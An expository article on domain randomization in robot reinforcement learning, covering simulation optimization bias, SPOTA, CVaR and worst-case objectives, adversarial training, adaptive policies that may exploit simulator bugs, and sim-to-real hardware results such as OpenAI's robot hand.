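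With n = 30, the bias in their example is about 0.91 metres. That is the error in the winning score. A player would probably care more about how much worse a particular setting is than the best one. This is the optimality gap. For a candidate policy π_c it is

G(π_c) = max over π of J̄(π) − J̄(π_c).

(The 2018 paper uses the name "simulation optimization bias" for this gap, which can cause confusion.) The candidate setting in the catapult example has a true gap of about 4.23 metres. To estimate the gap from a sample, one replaces both family scores with sample scores:

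Ĝₙ(π_c) = max over π of Ĵₙ(π) − Ĵₙ(π_c).

This gives about 4.97 metres. The estimate is too high because its first term is the best score on a sample. If the candidate was chosen without using that sample, the estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly bₙ on average. In the catapult example, the excess is 0.74 metres instead of 0.91 because chance in the 30 draws also affects the candidate's own score.

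An estimate that tends to be too high is useful for safety, because an engineer who relies on it to accept a policy will usually have overstated the loss. Muratore and colleagues go further and write that the estimate cannot be lower than the true gap, but the result of Mak and colleagues supports this only on average. Suppose the candidate is the trick, whose true gap is 10 − 3 = 7, and the test uses a single simulator. Nine times out of ten, the gait scores 10 and the trick scores 0, so the estimated gap is 10. One time in ten, the simulator has the faulty setting and the trick is the best policy there, so the estimated gap is 0. The average is 9, which is the true gap plus the bias of 2, but anyone who drew the faulty simulator would conclude that the trick was optimal.

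### SPOTA

A single estimate is therefore not enough to decide when to stop training. Muratore and colleagues built Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment (SPOTA), an algorithm that makes many estimates and puts an upper bound on the gap. It adapts an approach from operations research. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) reviews a procedure that solves perhaps 30 separate optimization problems to get a confidence interval for the gap.

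SPOTA first draws a set of simulators and trains a candidate policy on them. It then draws several fresh sets and trains a reference policy on each, starting from a copy of the candidate. It needs fresh sets because the candidate would look unbeatable on the simulators it trained on. SPOTA then runs the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators that reference policy trained on, with the same starting positions and random noise for both, and records how much better the reference policy does. If the candidate learned to exploit a quirk of its own set, a reference policy that learned a sounder strategy on another set should beat it on that set.

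The mean of these differences estimates the gap. To see how far chance might have shifted the mean, SPOTA uses a bootstrap. It draws a new list of differences at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, takes the mean, and does this many times. If the original mean is 50 and 5% of the resampled means are below 42, the upper bound on the gap at 95% confidence is 2 × 50 − 42 = 58. If the bound is below a threshold the engineer set in advance, training ends and SPOTA returns the candidate. Otherwise SPOTA trains a new candidate and new references on larger sets of simulators.

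With ten reference policies and equally large sets, this check leaves only one eleventh of the simulated experience for training the policy that will run on the robot. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that using all the experience to train a single policy would probably make that policy more robust, but there would then be no estimate of the gap.

The bound is also only approximate. The theorem requires the best possible policy on each fresh set, but reinforcement learning finds one that is only better than similar policies. A reference policy can do worse than the candidate, and SPOTA then records a difference of zero. If all the reference runs miss a much better policy, the gap looks smaller than it is. Starting each run from the candidate makes this more likely. The bootstrap also treats the differences as independent, although many of them involve the same reference policy.

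In the first test, a simulated robot arm balanced a ball on a plate. A return above 350 meant excellent balancing, and a return below 100 meant complete failure. One SPOTA policy had an upper bound of 55.34, so its average loss was probably at most about 55 points. A policy with that average loss could still fail badly in individual simulators. This one did fail when the plate was very slippery and its commands arrived late, though some of the tested settings were outside its training range.

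### What if every simulator has the error?

The theorem compares a sample of simulators with the distribution ν they were drawn from, and does not include the real robot. Applying the result to hardware requires assuming that the robot behaves like another draw from ν. Muratore and colleagues include this assumption in their later description of the bias, which covers transfer to a target "originating from the same distribution".

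Comparing simulators cannot reveal an error they all share. If the trick in the example instead scored 30 in every simulator and 0 on the robot, the best sample score and the best family score would both be 30, so the bias would be zero however many simulators were sampled. SPOTA would not detect the problem either. The reference policies would learn the same trick on their own simulators, so none would beat the candidate, and training would stop after the first round with an estimated gap of zero.

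Sampling luck is also the easier problem to fix. The theorem gives no rate at which the bias shrinks, but Peng and colleagues trained on roughly a million different simulators, and with that many, the bias is unlikely to be the main reason a policy fails on the robot. Structural errors do not shrink as the sample grows, because every new draw uses the same equations and code.

In a small test within the ball-balancing study, Muratore and colleagues trained policies in the Vortex physics engine and ran them in Bullet, with the settings matched as closely as possible. They point out that this violates the theorem's assumption, because the two engines process some parameters, such as friction coefficients, differently. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, and a policy trained without randomization lost more than the randomized ones. So randomization can help with differences that the theorem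 does not cover. SPOTA's policies later worked on two real machines too, but the bound gives no guarantee in either case.

Other mathematical results on domain randomization rest on the same assumption. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) compares the trained policy with the best possible policy for the real world. If there are finitely many simulators and they differ clearly from one another, the total loss grows no faster than the cube of the logarithm of the number of steps, so the loss per step becomes negligible over a long task. This result applies to an adaptive policy and requires that one of the simulators match the real world exactly. It also requires that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time on average, which rules out mistakes it cannot recover from.

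Fitting the simulators to recordings from the real robot does not remove the problem. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) studies a method that chooses the distribution over simulators that makes the recorded movements most probable. If the family of simulators contains the real robot and the recordings are informative enough, the distribution converges to the robot's true parameters as the data grow. Otherwise, if the family does not contain the robot, the distribution converges to the best fit within that family. For example, a simulator that leaves out the drop in battery voltage under load might fit the recordings best with motors that are slightly too weak for gentle movements and still too strong for violent ones. The simulator could then still reward a full-torque jump that the real robot cannot perform.

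### Small shared errors

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a constructed example to show that even a small structural error can make a policy unsafe. A robot chooses between two actions, each of which may lead to a high-reward but risky state, and a safety rule limits the chance of ending up there. Suppose the limit is 55%. In every simulator, the first action leads to the risky state 55% of the time and the second 50%, but in reality the figures are 60% and 55%. Training picks the first action because it yields more reward and just satisfies the limit in simulation. The real robot then exceeds the limit, though only by five percentage points. No choice of ν changes this, since every simulator has the same wrong figures. As, Qu and colleagues chose the limit to make the example work.

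Small errors can add up over a longer task. As and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions,

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average mismatch.

Cost means the total of unsafe events, such as collisions, and γ is the discount factor from the definition of the return. L measures how sharply the expected future cost changes when the robot's state changes slightly. The mismatch is the distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state in reality. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99 times L, so a tiny error at each step can allow a large error in the total.

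The bound is connected to exploitation because the average in its last term is over the situations that this particular policy gets into. A simulator that is accurate in nearly all situations can still mispredict how well a policy will do if the policy spends its time in the others. If the errors in those situations raise the reward or hide a penalty, training pushes the policy towards them. A simulator's accuracy on ordinary movements is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the movements that optimization will favour.

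A further result in the same work separates the error that more simulators remove from the error that they leave. For any state and action, the worst mismatch between a simulator and reality is, with high probability, at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n.

Here v is how much the n sampled simulators disagree about the next state, ε is an upper limit on how far the real dynamics are from the average simulator, and the Cs are constants apart from factors that grow very slowly with n. Going from 100 simulators to 10,000 makes the third term roughly ten times smaller and the fourth roughly a hundred times smaller, but it does not change ε, which As and colleagues call "irreducible model mismatch". Their measure of distance also becomes infinite if the real robot can do something that is impossible in every simulator, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

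As and colleagues use v as a warning sign and train the policy to avoid situations in which the simulators disagree. This makes sense where disagreement tends to go with error. But v gives no warning about the sagging battery if all the simulators leave it out, because they would all predict the same wrong jump.

It is unclear how much of the reality gap comes from structural error. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) describes it as the dominant part, and lists play between gears, delays, contact and unmodelled friction. But its experiments did not measure this, because they used a second simulator with the same equations as a stand-in for reality. The paper also suggests that broad randomization should be most useful against structural error. That is plausible for a policy that is only badly prepared, since practice with random pushes and varied friction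 could give it enough margin to cope with a force that no simulator contains, but it is less plausible for a policy that exploits the mismatch.

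## Should a policy be trained for the average simulator or the worst one?

A policy trained on many simulators earns a different return in each, but the learning algorithm needs a single number to maximize. Domain randomization usually uses the mean. A high mean can come from decent returns everywhere or from huge returns in the few simulators where an exploit works. Some researchers therefore score a policy by its returns in the simulators where it does badly.

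### Three objectives

The average-case objective is the one in the definition of domain randomization:

maximize E_{ξ∼ν}[ J(π, ξ) ].

The worst-case objective counts only the simulator in which the policy earns least:

maximize min over ξ of J(π, ξ).

Training for the worst simulator comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that usually sets bounds on a machine's unknown properties without assuming how likely each value within those bounds is.

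Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a compromise that takes the mean of the lowest returns:

maximize E[ J(π, ξ) | J(π, ξ) ≤ q_ε(π) ].

Here ε is a fraction that the engineer picks, and q_ε(π) is the return that policy π stays at or below in that fraction of simulators. With 100 equally likely simulators and ε = 0.1, the objective is the mean of the ten lowest returns. Setting ε to 1 gives the average case, and shrinking it towards 0 gives the worst case. Different policies can do worst in different simulators, so the ten simulators that determine the objective can change as the policy learns.

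### An exploit that works in one simulator

Suppose a gait that exploits no bugs earns a reward of 10 in every simulator, while one that exploits a particular bug earns 60 in the one simulator with that bug and 0 in the rest.

| Behaviour | Mean of 5 simulators | Mean of 10 simulators | Mean of the lowest 40% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gait | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit, bug in one simulator | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
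| Exploit, bug in every simulator | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With five simulators, the exploit scores higher than the gait on the average-case objective, 12 to 10. With ten, the gait scores higher, 10 to 6. The gait scores higher both times on the worst-case objective and on CVaR at 40%. But if every simulator has the bug, the exploit scores higher on all three objectives, even though it may earn nothing on the real robot.

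The larger set helps only because the five extra simulators lack the bug. If a fraction p of the simulators have it, the exploit averages 60p, which beats the gait whenever p is above one sixth. Drawing new simulators for every episode doesn't change p, so if a fifth of the distribution has the bug, the exploit still averages about 12 after a million draws. Under CVaR with ε = 0.1, the exploit wins only if more than eleven twelfths of the simulators have the bug.

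Training for the worst case has weaknesses too. If we add a sixth simulator with a floor so slippery that every behaviour earns 0, the gait and the exploit both have a worst case of 0, so the objective ranks them equally. The exploit still has the higher average, 10 to 8.3. But the gait has the higher mean over its lowest two returns, 5 to 0, which is a good reason to prefer CVaR to the strict worst case.

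Training for the worst simulator can select an exploit that training for the average would not. Suppose a normal walking gait earns 10 in four simulators but only 2 in a fifth, which has a slippery floor. A shuffling policy earns 7 in the first four and 8 in the fifth, where it exploits a contact error. The gait has the better average, 8.4 to 7.2, but the shuffle has the better worst case, 7 to 2. Worst-case training gives the most weight to the hardest simulators, so a policy gains more by exploiting errors in them.

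### EPOpt

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned the CVaR objective into a training method. In each iteration, it draws 240 sets of simulator properties and runs the current policy once in each. It ranks the runs by return and updates the policy on only the lowest fraction ε (24 runs when ε = 0.1). If an exploit works in one simulator out of five, its successful runs rank at the top and are discarded, so they never reinforce the exploit.

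The program also discards the best runs of honest behaviour, which makes a good policy hard to discover. Learning was unstable when the team used a small ε from the start, so they trained with ε = 1 for the first 100 iterations and the smaller value for the last 100. In the example with five simulators, the first half of this training would favour the exploit, and the second half would have to undo it.

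They tested the method in MuJoCo on a simulated one-legged hopper rewarded mostly for forward speed. During training, they varied the hopper's torso mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. They then ran each policy over a grid of these values. The 10th percentile in the table is the return that one run in ten falls below.

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
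|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with typical values | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many simulators, ε = 1 (average case) | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many simulators, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the simulator had the largest effect on the mean. Then training on the worst tenth of runs (ε = 0.1) instead of the average lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Lowering ε to 0.05 made both figures worse, perhaps because each update used only 12 runs. Training on the worst half (ε = 0.5) brought no benefit, so the choice of ε matters a good deal.

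The hopper trained on the worst tenth also coped with a wide range of torso masses when the mass was fixed during training, though it did better when the mass was varied. This suggests that training on the worst cases may also help with errors that nobody thought to randomize. But a wrong mass is still a parameter error, and the experiment did not test whether CVaR removes exploits.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, compared EPOpt with their own SPOTA, which maximizes the average, and with training in a single simulator. They varied one property at a time in simulations of a ball-balancing plate and a cart that balances a pole. EPOpt and SPOTA both kept their performance over a wider range than the policy from a single simulator. However, EPOpt traded some performance in nominal simulators, those near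 the manufacturer's stated values, for better performance in hard ones, such as those with low friction. The hopper showed a similar trade-off, with its median falling by about 5% between ε = 1 and ε = 0.1. If the real robot is close to nominal, the engineer gives up performance for protection that the robot seldom needs.

Neither random sampling nor EPOpt handles rare but important simulators well. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019) tested both on a simulated four-legged robot that had a 5% chance of damage whenever it ran faster than a set speed. Damage brought a large penalty and ended the episode. Under both methods, performance dropped after about 750 iterations because the robot learned to run too fast and saw too little damage to learn otherwise. Paul and colleagues got better results with a program that learns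 how often to show each condition, which raised the chance of damage during training to around 50%. They also criticize EPOpt for wasting most of its simulated experience, but acknowledge that its objective differs from theirs.

For exploits, the equivalent danger is a simulator that would expose the exploit but is rarely drawn. The worst case over the whole family would include that simulator, but in practice training can only use the worst simulator it has drawn.

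### Training against an adversary

Instead of waiting for bad conditions to turn up by chance, a program can learn to produce them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second policy, the adversary, to push the simulated robot off balance. The adversary receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Training holds the adversary fixed while the robot's policy improves, then holds the robot's policy fixed while the adversary improves, and repeats. If ω is the adversary's policy, the objective is

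max over π of min over ω of J(π, ω).

The method treats modelling errors as extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force at the feet that opposes their motion. Pinto and colleagues relate their method to CVaR because an adversary steers the robot into its worst episodes. Raising the limit on the adversary's force corresponds to choosing a smaller fraction ε. If the adversary is too strong, learning becomes unstable, and in the extreme case the robot can never succeed at the task.

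"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" trained 50 policies per task against an adversary and tested them without one. The best policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for ordinary training. On three other tasks, the best scores were about equal. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when masses and friction changed. But the comparison policies trained in a single simulator with no disturbances, so the experiment doesn't show whether an adversary works better than domain randomization.

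Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against one adversary is often not enough to make a policy robust, because the policy can overfit to that adversary. They give the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over once the wind stops.

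Their remedy is to train several adversaries and pick one at random for each episode. A robot that learns to cancel one adversary's wind is vulnerable to another that blows from the opposite side. When the team tested policies against adversaries from other training runs, those trained against a single adversary did very badly, while those trained against three mostly coped. The team then tested policies in simulators with unfamiliar combinations of friction on different parts of the body. The table gives the mean returns over ten training runs.

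| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Domain randomization did best on the hopper and the four-legged Ant, but on HalfCheetah it did worse than training with no variation. The HalfCheetah policy ran well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that this happens because maximizing an average lets a policy gain in one part of the range at the expense of another.

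That can't be the whole explanation, because the randomized policy also scored lower on the range it was trained on, with 3,864 against 5,659 for the policy trained without variation. It had been trained to maximize the average score over that range, so the optimization must also have fallen short, and the team accepts that optimization difficulties were partly to blame. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method.

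Later work has not settled how to train the adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports good results from updating only the few adversaries that hurt the policy most. Updating the whole group produced a policy that did badly even against the worst adversary in that group. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Vinitsky and colleagues, who updated all of their adversaries. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) addresses a different problem. The adversary can learn faster than the robot and push so hard that training becomes unstable. The paper's method scores the adversary by the harm it causes relative to the squared size of its pushes, so the adversary gains less by simply pushing harder.

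An adversary protects against an exploit only if its pushes can disrupt that exploit. A trick that needs two corners to meet at an exact angle may be easy to disrupt, but box surfing, in which the hide-and-seek players rode on boxes they were dragging, probably isn't. In the example, if every simulator has the bug and the adversary can take at most 20 points off any behaviour, the exploit still earns at least 40. The adversary also acts inside the same physics engine, and its pushes don't correct the engine's equations.

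### Policies that recognize their simulator

So far, each policy in the example has behaved the same way in every simulator. An adaptive policy, which uses its memory to infer the dynamics, could exploit the bug in simulators that have it and walk normally in the others.

| Behaviour | Mean of 5 simulators | Mean of 10 simulators | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploit everywhere | 12 | 6 | 0 |
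| Exploit only where the bug exists | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Under the average-case objective, the selective exploit scores higher than the gait with five simulators and with ten. Its average is 10 + 50p, which is above the gait's 10 however rare the bug is. Making the bug rarer therefore shrinks the selective exploit's advantage but never removes it, whereas the plain exploit scores below the gait once the bug is rare enough. Under the worst-case objective, the selective exploit scores 10, the same as the gait, so this objective does not rule it out.

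That tie holds only if the policy loses no points by identifying its simulator. If it loses 1 point this way in every simulator, its worst case drops to 9, and the gait scores higher under the worst-case objective. The policy's average over five simulators is still 19. So even a small loss from testing makes the worst-case objective a defense, while under the average-case objective the policy would still beat the gait with any loss below 10 points.

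If a motor command moves an arm less than expected, an adaptive policy can infer that the arm is probably heavy or its joints are stiff. A common way to train such a policy has two stages, which *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes for walking robots. First, a "teacher" policy learns by reinforcement learning with access to the true properties in the simulator, which a small network compresses into a short code. A "student" then learns to estimate the same code from the last few observations and actions, since properties such as friction can't be read directly from the real robot. Other teams use a recurrent network, which carries numbers from one step to the next and can learn to store the same information in them.

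Memory helps transfer because a policy without it has to find one behaviour that suits both light and heavy pucks, while an adaptive policy can push each with the right force. Peng and colleagues found that memory let their policies cope with more variation in training and do better on real dynamics. Chen and colleagues also stress the importance of memory in their theoretical work.

A policy that could identify its simulator immediately, without losing any return, could fit each simulator as closely as if it had trained there alone. Its gain over the best policy that can't identify the simulator would equal the simulation optimization bias for a sample of one simulator, which is 20 − 12 = 8 in the example with five simulators. Some of that fitting is what the engineer wants, such as pushing harder on a heavy puck, but some may be exploitation, and the engineer can't tell the two apart from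 the return.

Experiments on Cassie, a real two-legged robot, support both points. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that its recurrent policies encoded important properties of the dynamics in their memory, though it warns that memory increases the potential for overfitting. The recurrent policies transferred reliably only when trained with varied dynamics, so randomization was enough to control the overfitting in this case. But these experiments did not test whether an adaptive policy would exploit a planted bug only in the simulators that had it, so the danger of selective exploitation is still inferred from the training objective.

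The harm from a selective exploit depends on how the real robot responds. If it responds like the simulators without the bug, the policy walks without using the exploit and earns 10. If it responds like the simulator with the bug, the policy tries the exploit and fails. The robot may also respond like none of the simulators, and then the policy's guess about which one it matches is unreliable. Queeney and colleagues point out that adaptation is reliable only for the kinds of dynamics seen in training.

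The GRAM method prepares for unfamiliar dynamics by producing many slightly different estimates of the code. If the estimates agree, the policy uses their mean. The more they disagree, the further the policy shifts from the mean towards a fixed fallback code, which it has learned to associate with robust behaviour by training against an adversary. This combines the average-case and worst-case approaches in one policy. It is a sensible precaution, but it would not stop a selective exploit on a robot that resembles the faulty simulator, because the estimates would agree.

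Training with a teacher could make selective exploitation easier to learn. The teacher is given the simulator's properties directly, so it doesn't have to test for them. If the bug goes with one of those properties, such as very low friction, the teacher can learn to exploit it whenever that property is present. The student then learns to imitate the exploit, to the extent that the robot's movements reveal the friction. *Distilled Domain Randomization* (Brosseit, Hahner and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate teacher in each simulator and then one student to imitate them all, so each teacher can fit its own simulator, including its errors.

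It is easy to check a policy's highest returns as well as its lowest. A policy that earns 60 in one simulator and 10 in each of the other four has an unremarkable worst case, but the 60 is a good reason to watch a recording of that run, because the policy may be exploiting an error in that simulator.

### What robotics uses

Researchers usually train a policy for its average performance across simulators. Brosseit and colleagues give this as the goal of domain randomization, and GRAM minimizes an average loss when it trains for adaptation. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores its controller by the mean return over a family of simulators. The average is also the easiest objective to use, because an ordinary learning algorithm needs no changes, every run contributes to the update, and there is no need to choose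 ε or the strength of an adversary.

Recent evidence suggests that it may be worth giving some attention to the worst returns. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) maximizes the mean return of a four-legged robot but requires the CVaR of that return to stay above a threshold, which rises as the policy improves. Methods that maximized CVaR directly tended to learn less from successful runs, for the same reason as EPOpt. With the constraint, training started slowly but ended at about the same return as ordinary training.

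In unfamiliar simulated conditions, the constrained policies achieved nearly twice the return of an ordinary policy trained in the same randomized simulator, both on average and in the worst cases. The focus on bad outcomes did not reduce average performance here, at least once conditions changed. But the training ranges were narrow and covered only the gain and damping of the joints and some sensor noise, on flat ground. An average-case policy trained with wider ranges might have closed part of the gap.

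Zeng and Dixit also argue that any ε chosen in advance is likely to be wrong, because nobody knows how difficult the real conditions will be. They train several policies with different values of ε and let the robot try them, favouring those that earn the highest return. The robot settles on the best one within two minutes. Because this selection uses returns from the real robot, it would drop a policy whose simulated score came from an exploit that doesn't work in reality, but the robot must be able to survive the failed attempts.

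What a team varies in simulation may matter more than whether it trains for the average or the worst simulator. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared parameter randomization with a method that disturbs the simulated joint torques. The tests put a real humanoid on soft ground with modified feet and extra batteries, all outside the training conditions. Every policy trained with parameter randomization collapsed, while every policy trained with torque disturbances walked steadily.

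## How well do policies trained this way work on real robots?

Policies trained with domain randomization usually work on the real robot, though less well than in simulation. Policies trained for the same task in a single simulator usually fail on the real robot. The best evidence comes from four comparisons, three from 2017 to 2019 and one from 2026, in which a team trained both kinds of policy and ran them on the same robot. Most used only about ten trials per policy, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. It is much less clear why randomization helped, and whether it did so by removing the benefit of exploiting simulator errors.

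### Pushing a puck

Peng and colleagues ran four of their puck-pushing policies on a real arm. They placed the puck and the target at random within a square 30 centimetres across, and counted a trial as a success if the puck was on target at the end. They had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the joints of the real and simulated arms followed clearly different paths when given the same commands.

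| Policy | Success in varied simulators | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The fair test of randomization compares the two policies without memory. The one trained with randomization succeeded in 8 of 12 trials and the one trained without it in none of 10, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The policy trained without randomization had succeeded 51% of the time in simulators with random properties. If the real arm had been a typical draw from those simulators, ten failures in a row would have had less than one chance in a thousand, so the real arm was harder for this policy than most of the simulators.

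The benefit of memory is less certain, because with so few trials the difference between 89% and 67% could still be luck.

The team then trained more policies with memory, each time leaving one property fixed.

| Left out of the randomization | Success on the real arm | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's links | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions | 29% | 17 |
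| Sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Timing and sensor noise mattered most. Both concern how the policy connects to the robot and have little to do with the physics of pushing.

Peng and colleagues also attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck. The policy with memory still succeeded 91% of the time. The packet reduced friction, which training had varied, but it was also full of loose pieces, which none of the simulators modeled.

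### Two balancing machines

Muratore and colleagues tested policies on a real ball-balancing plate and a real cart with a pole. They compared their SPOTA algorithm and EPOpt, which both randomize the simulator's parameters, with ordinary training in one simulator set to the manufacturer's values. Each policy had 40 four-second runs on the plate, five from each of eight starting positions, and ten eight-second runs on the cart.

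The policy trained in the single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines it failed in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and in all ten with the pole. The randomized policies succeeded in most of their runs.

All of these policies were trained with sensor noise, so noise cannot explain the difference. Muratore and colleagues suspect that friction was the cause. In simulation, the policy trained on the manufacturer's values did badly when they changed the viscous friction, and the real plate's friction may have differed from the manufacturer's value. They say this could be checked by training several policies, each in a single simulator with a different friction value, and seeing whether any of them transfers. They did not run this test, because repeating it for each parameter could take a very long time.

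Every policy lost more performance on the cart than on the plate. The team attributes this to effects that the simulator left out, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Randomization reduced the loss from these omissions but did not eliminate it.

### A hand that turns a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) studies a much harder task. A five-fingered robot hand has to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target, or reaches 50 targets. The score is the number of targets reached.

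The team randomized three groups of properties:

- The physics group includes the size of the block, masses, friction, joint damping, motor gains and gravity.
- The second group is noise on the policy's observations.
- The third group, which they call unmodeled effects, consists of things their simulator lacked. They added play in the joints, delayed and noisy motor commands, tracking markers that freeze for a moment, and small random pushes on the block.

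Researchers trained five policies, leaving out different groups of randomizations, and ran each ten times on the same robot hand. They alternated between the policies so that any change in the hand would affect them all.

| Training | Median score | Mean score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 | 1 and 50 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 1 and 45 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 | 1 and 7 |
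| No unmodeled effects | 2 | 3.5 | 0 and 16 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 0 and 6 |

Leaving out either the physics group or the unmodeled effects was almost as bad as leaving out all the randomizations. The result for observation noise is unclear, perhaps because the motion-tracking system locating the block was very precise. When cameras located the block instead, leaving out this noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

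The row for unmodeled effects does not isolate the effect of variety. The real hand has play in its joints and delays in its motors, so leaving these out made the simulator less accurate as well as less varied. Each row also comes from a single trained policy, and another training run might have done somewhat better or worse.

Even the best policy did much worse on the real hand than in simulation. Its median score was 50 in simulation, while its ten scores on the hand ranged from 1 to 50. With an eight-sided prism in place of the block, the median was 30 in simulation and 5 on the hand. With a ball, the hand completed only a few rotations in a row. The team suggests this was because they had not randomized anything related to rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details missing from the simulator, such as the screw holes in the hand.

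Randomization also made training take much longer. A policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice to learn the task in one simulator, and about 100 years to do equally well with everything randomized. On OpenAI's computers that meant 50 hours of training instead of an hour and a half.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Engineers chose the randomization ranges in all these experiments. For the robot hand, they spent months adjusting the ranges and testing them on it. OpenAI's next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), automated the choice with a method called automatic domain randomization.

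Training starts in a single simulator, with parameter values measured on the real hand where possible. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. From time to time, the program sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws the others from their current ranges, runs the policy and records how many targets it reaches. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. It moves the limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, and back in if the average is below a low one.

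The team measures how wide the ranges have become with

H = (1/d) · [ log(h₁ − l₁) + … + log(h_d − l_d) ],

where d is the number of parameters and lᵢ and hᵢ are the limits of parameter i. If every range doubles, H rises by about 0.69.

They first tested the method on the block task, with ten real trials per policy.

| Policy | H | Mean score in simulation | Mean score on the hand | Median on the hand |
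|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as measured in 2018 | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| The same policy, run again in 2019 | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | – | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

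The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges and the "large" policy trained with automatic ones had the same training time and settings, so they are directly comparable. The automatic policy scored about five times as high on the robot hand, although it scored slightly lower in simulation. The simulation test used the same hand-chosen ranges that the first policy had trained on, so that policy's simulation score of 42.5 did not predict how well it would do on the robot.

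Policies trained with wider randomization ranges scored higher on the real robot hand. The typical range was about 3.6 times as wide for the "XXL" policy as for the "small" one. But the small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one training run at different times, and the two with the widest ranges trained even longer and on more computers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more training rather than wider ranges.

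When the team reran the unchanged 2018 policy a year later, its median dropped from 13 to 2. The team presumes that changes to the hand, its surroundings and the simulation caused the drop. A hardware success rate may therefore hold only for one robot in one condition, even if the policy was trained with domain randomization.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe measuring how informative simulated scores are by correlating simulated and real performance across a set of policies. A value near 1 means that policies that score better in simulation reliably score better on the robot. For the seven policies that OpenAI tested in 2019, the correlation between the mean scores is about 0.7. That is high enough to rule out the worst policies but not to choose between two that both score above 40.

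For the Rubik's Cube, the hand had to carry out a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The sequence scrambles a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. It is close to the worst case, because most scrambled cubes take fewer than 26 turns to solve. In ten trials, the policy trained with hand-chosen randomization ranges completed 1.8 of the 43 steps on average. The policy trained with the widest automatic ranges averaged 26.8 steps in its ten trials, getting at least halfway in six and finishing the sequence in two.

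These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. With only cameras, the hand got halfway in two trials and never finished.

The team barely calibrated the simulated cube, but they modelled the hand's tendons and fitted its simulated joint movements to recordings from the real hand, which improved performance significantly. They also trained the best policy for months, on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The Rubik's Cube result is therefore evidence for the combination of wide randomization ranges, a better simulator and long training.

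### The position in 2025 and 2026

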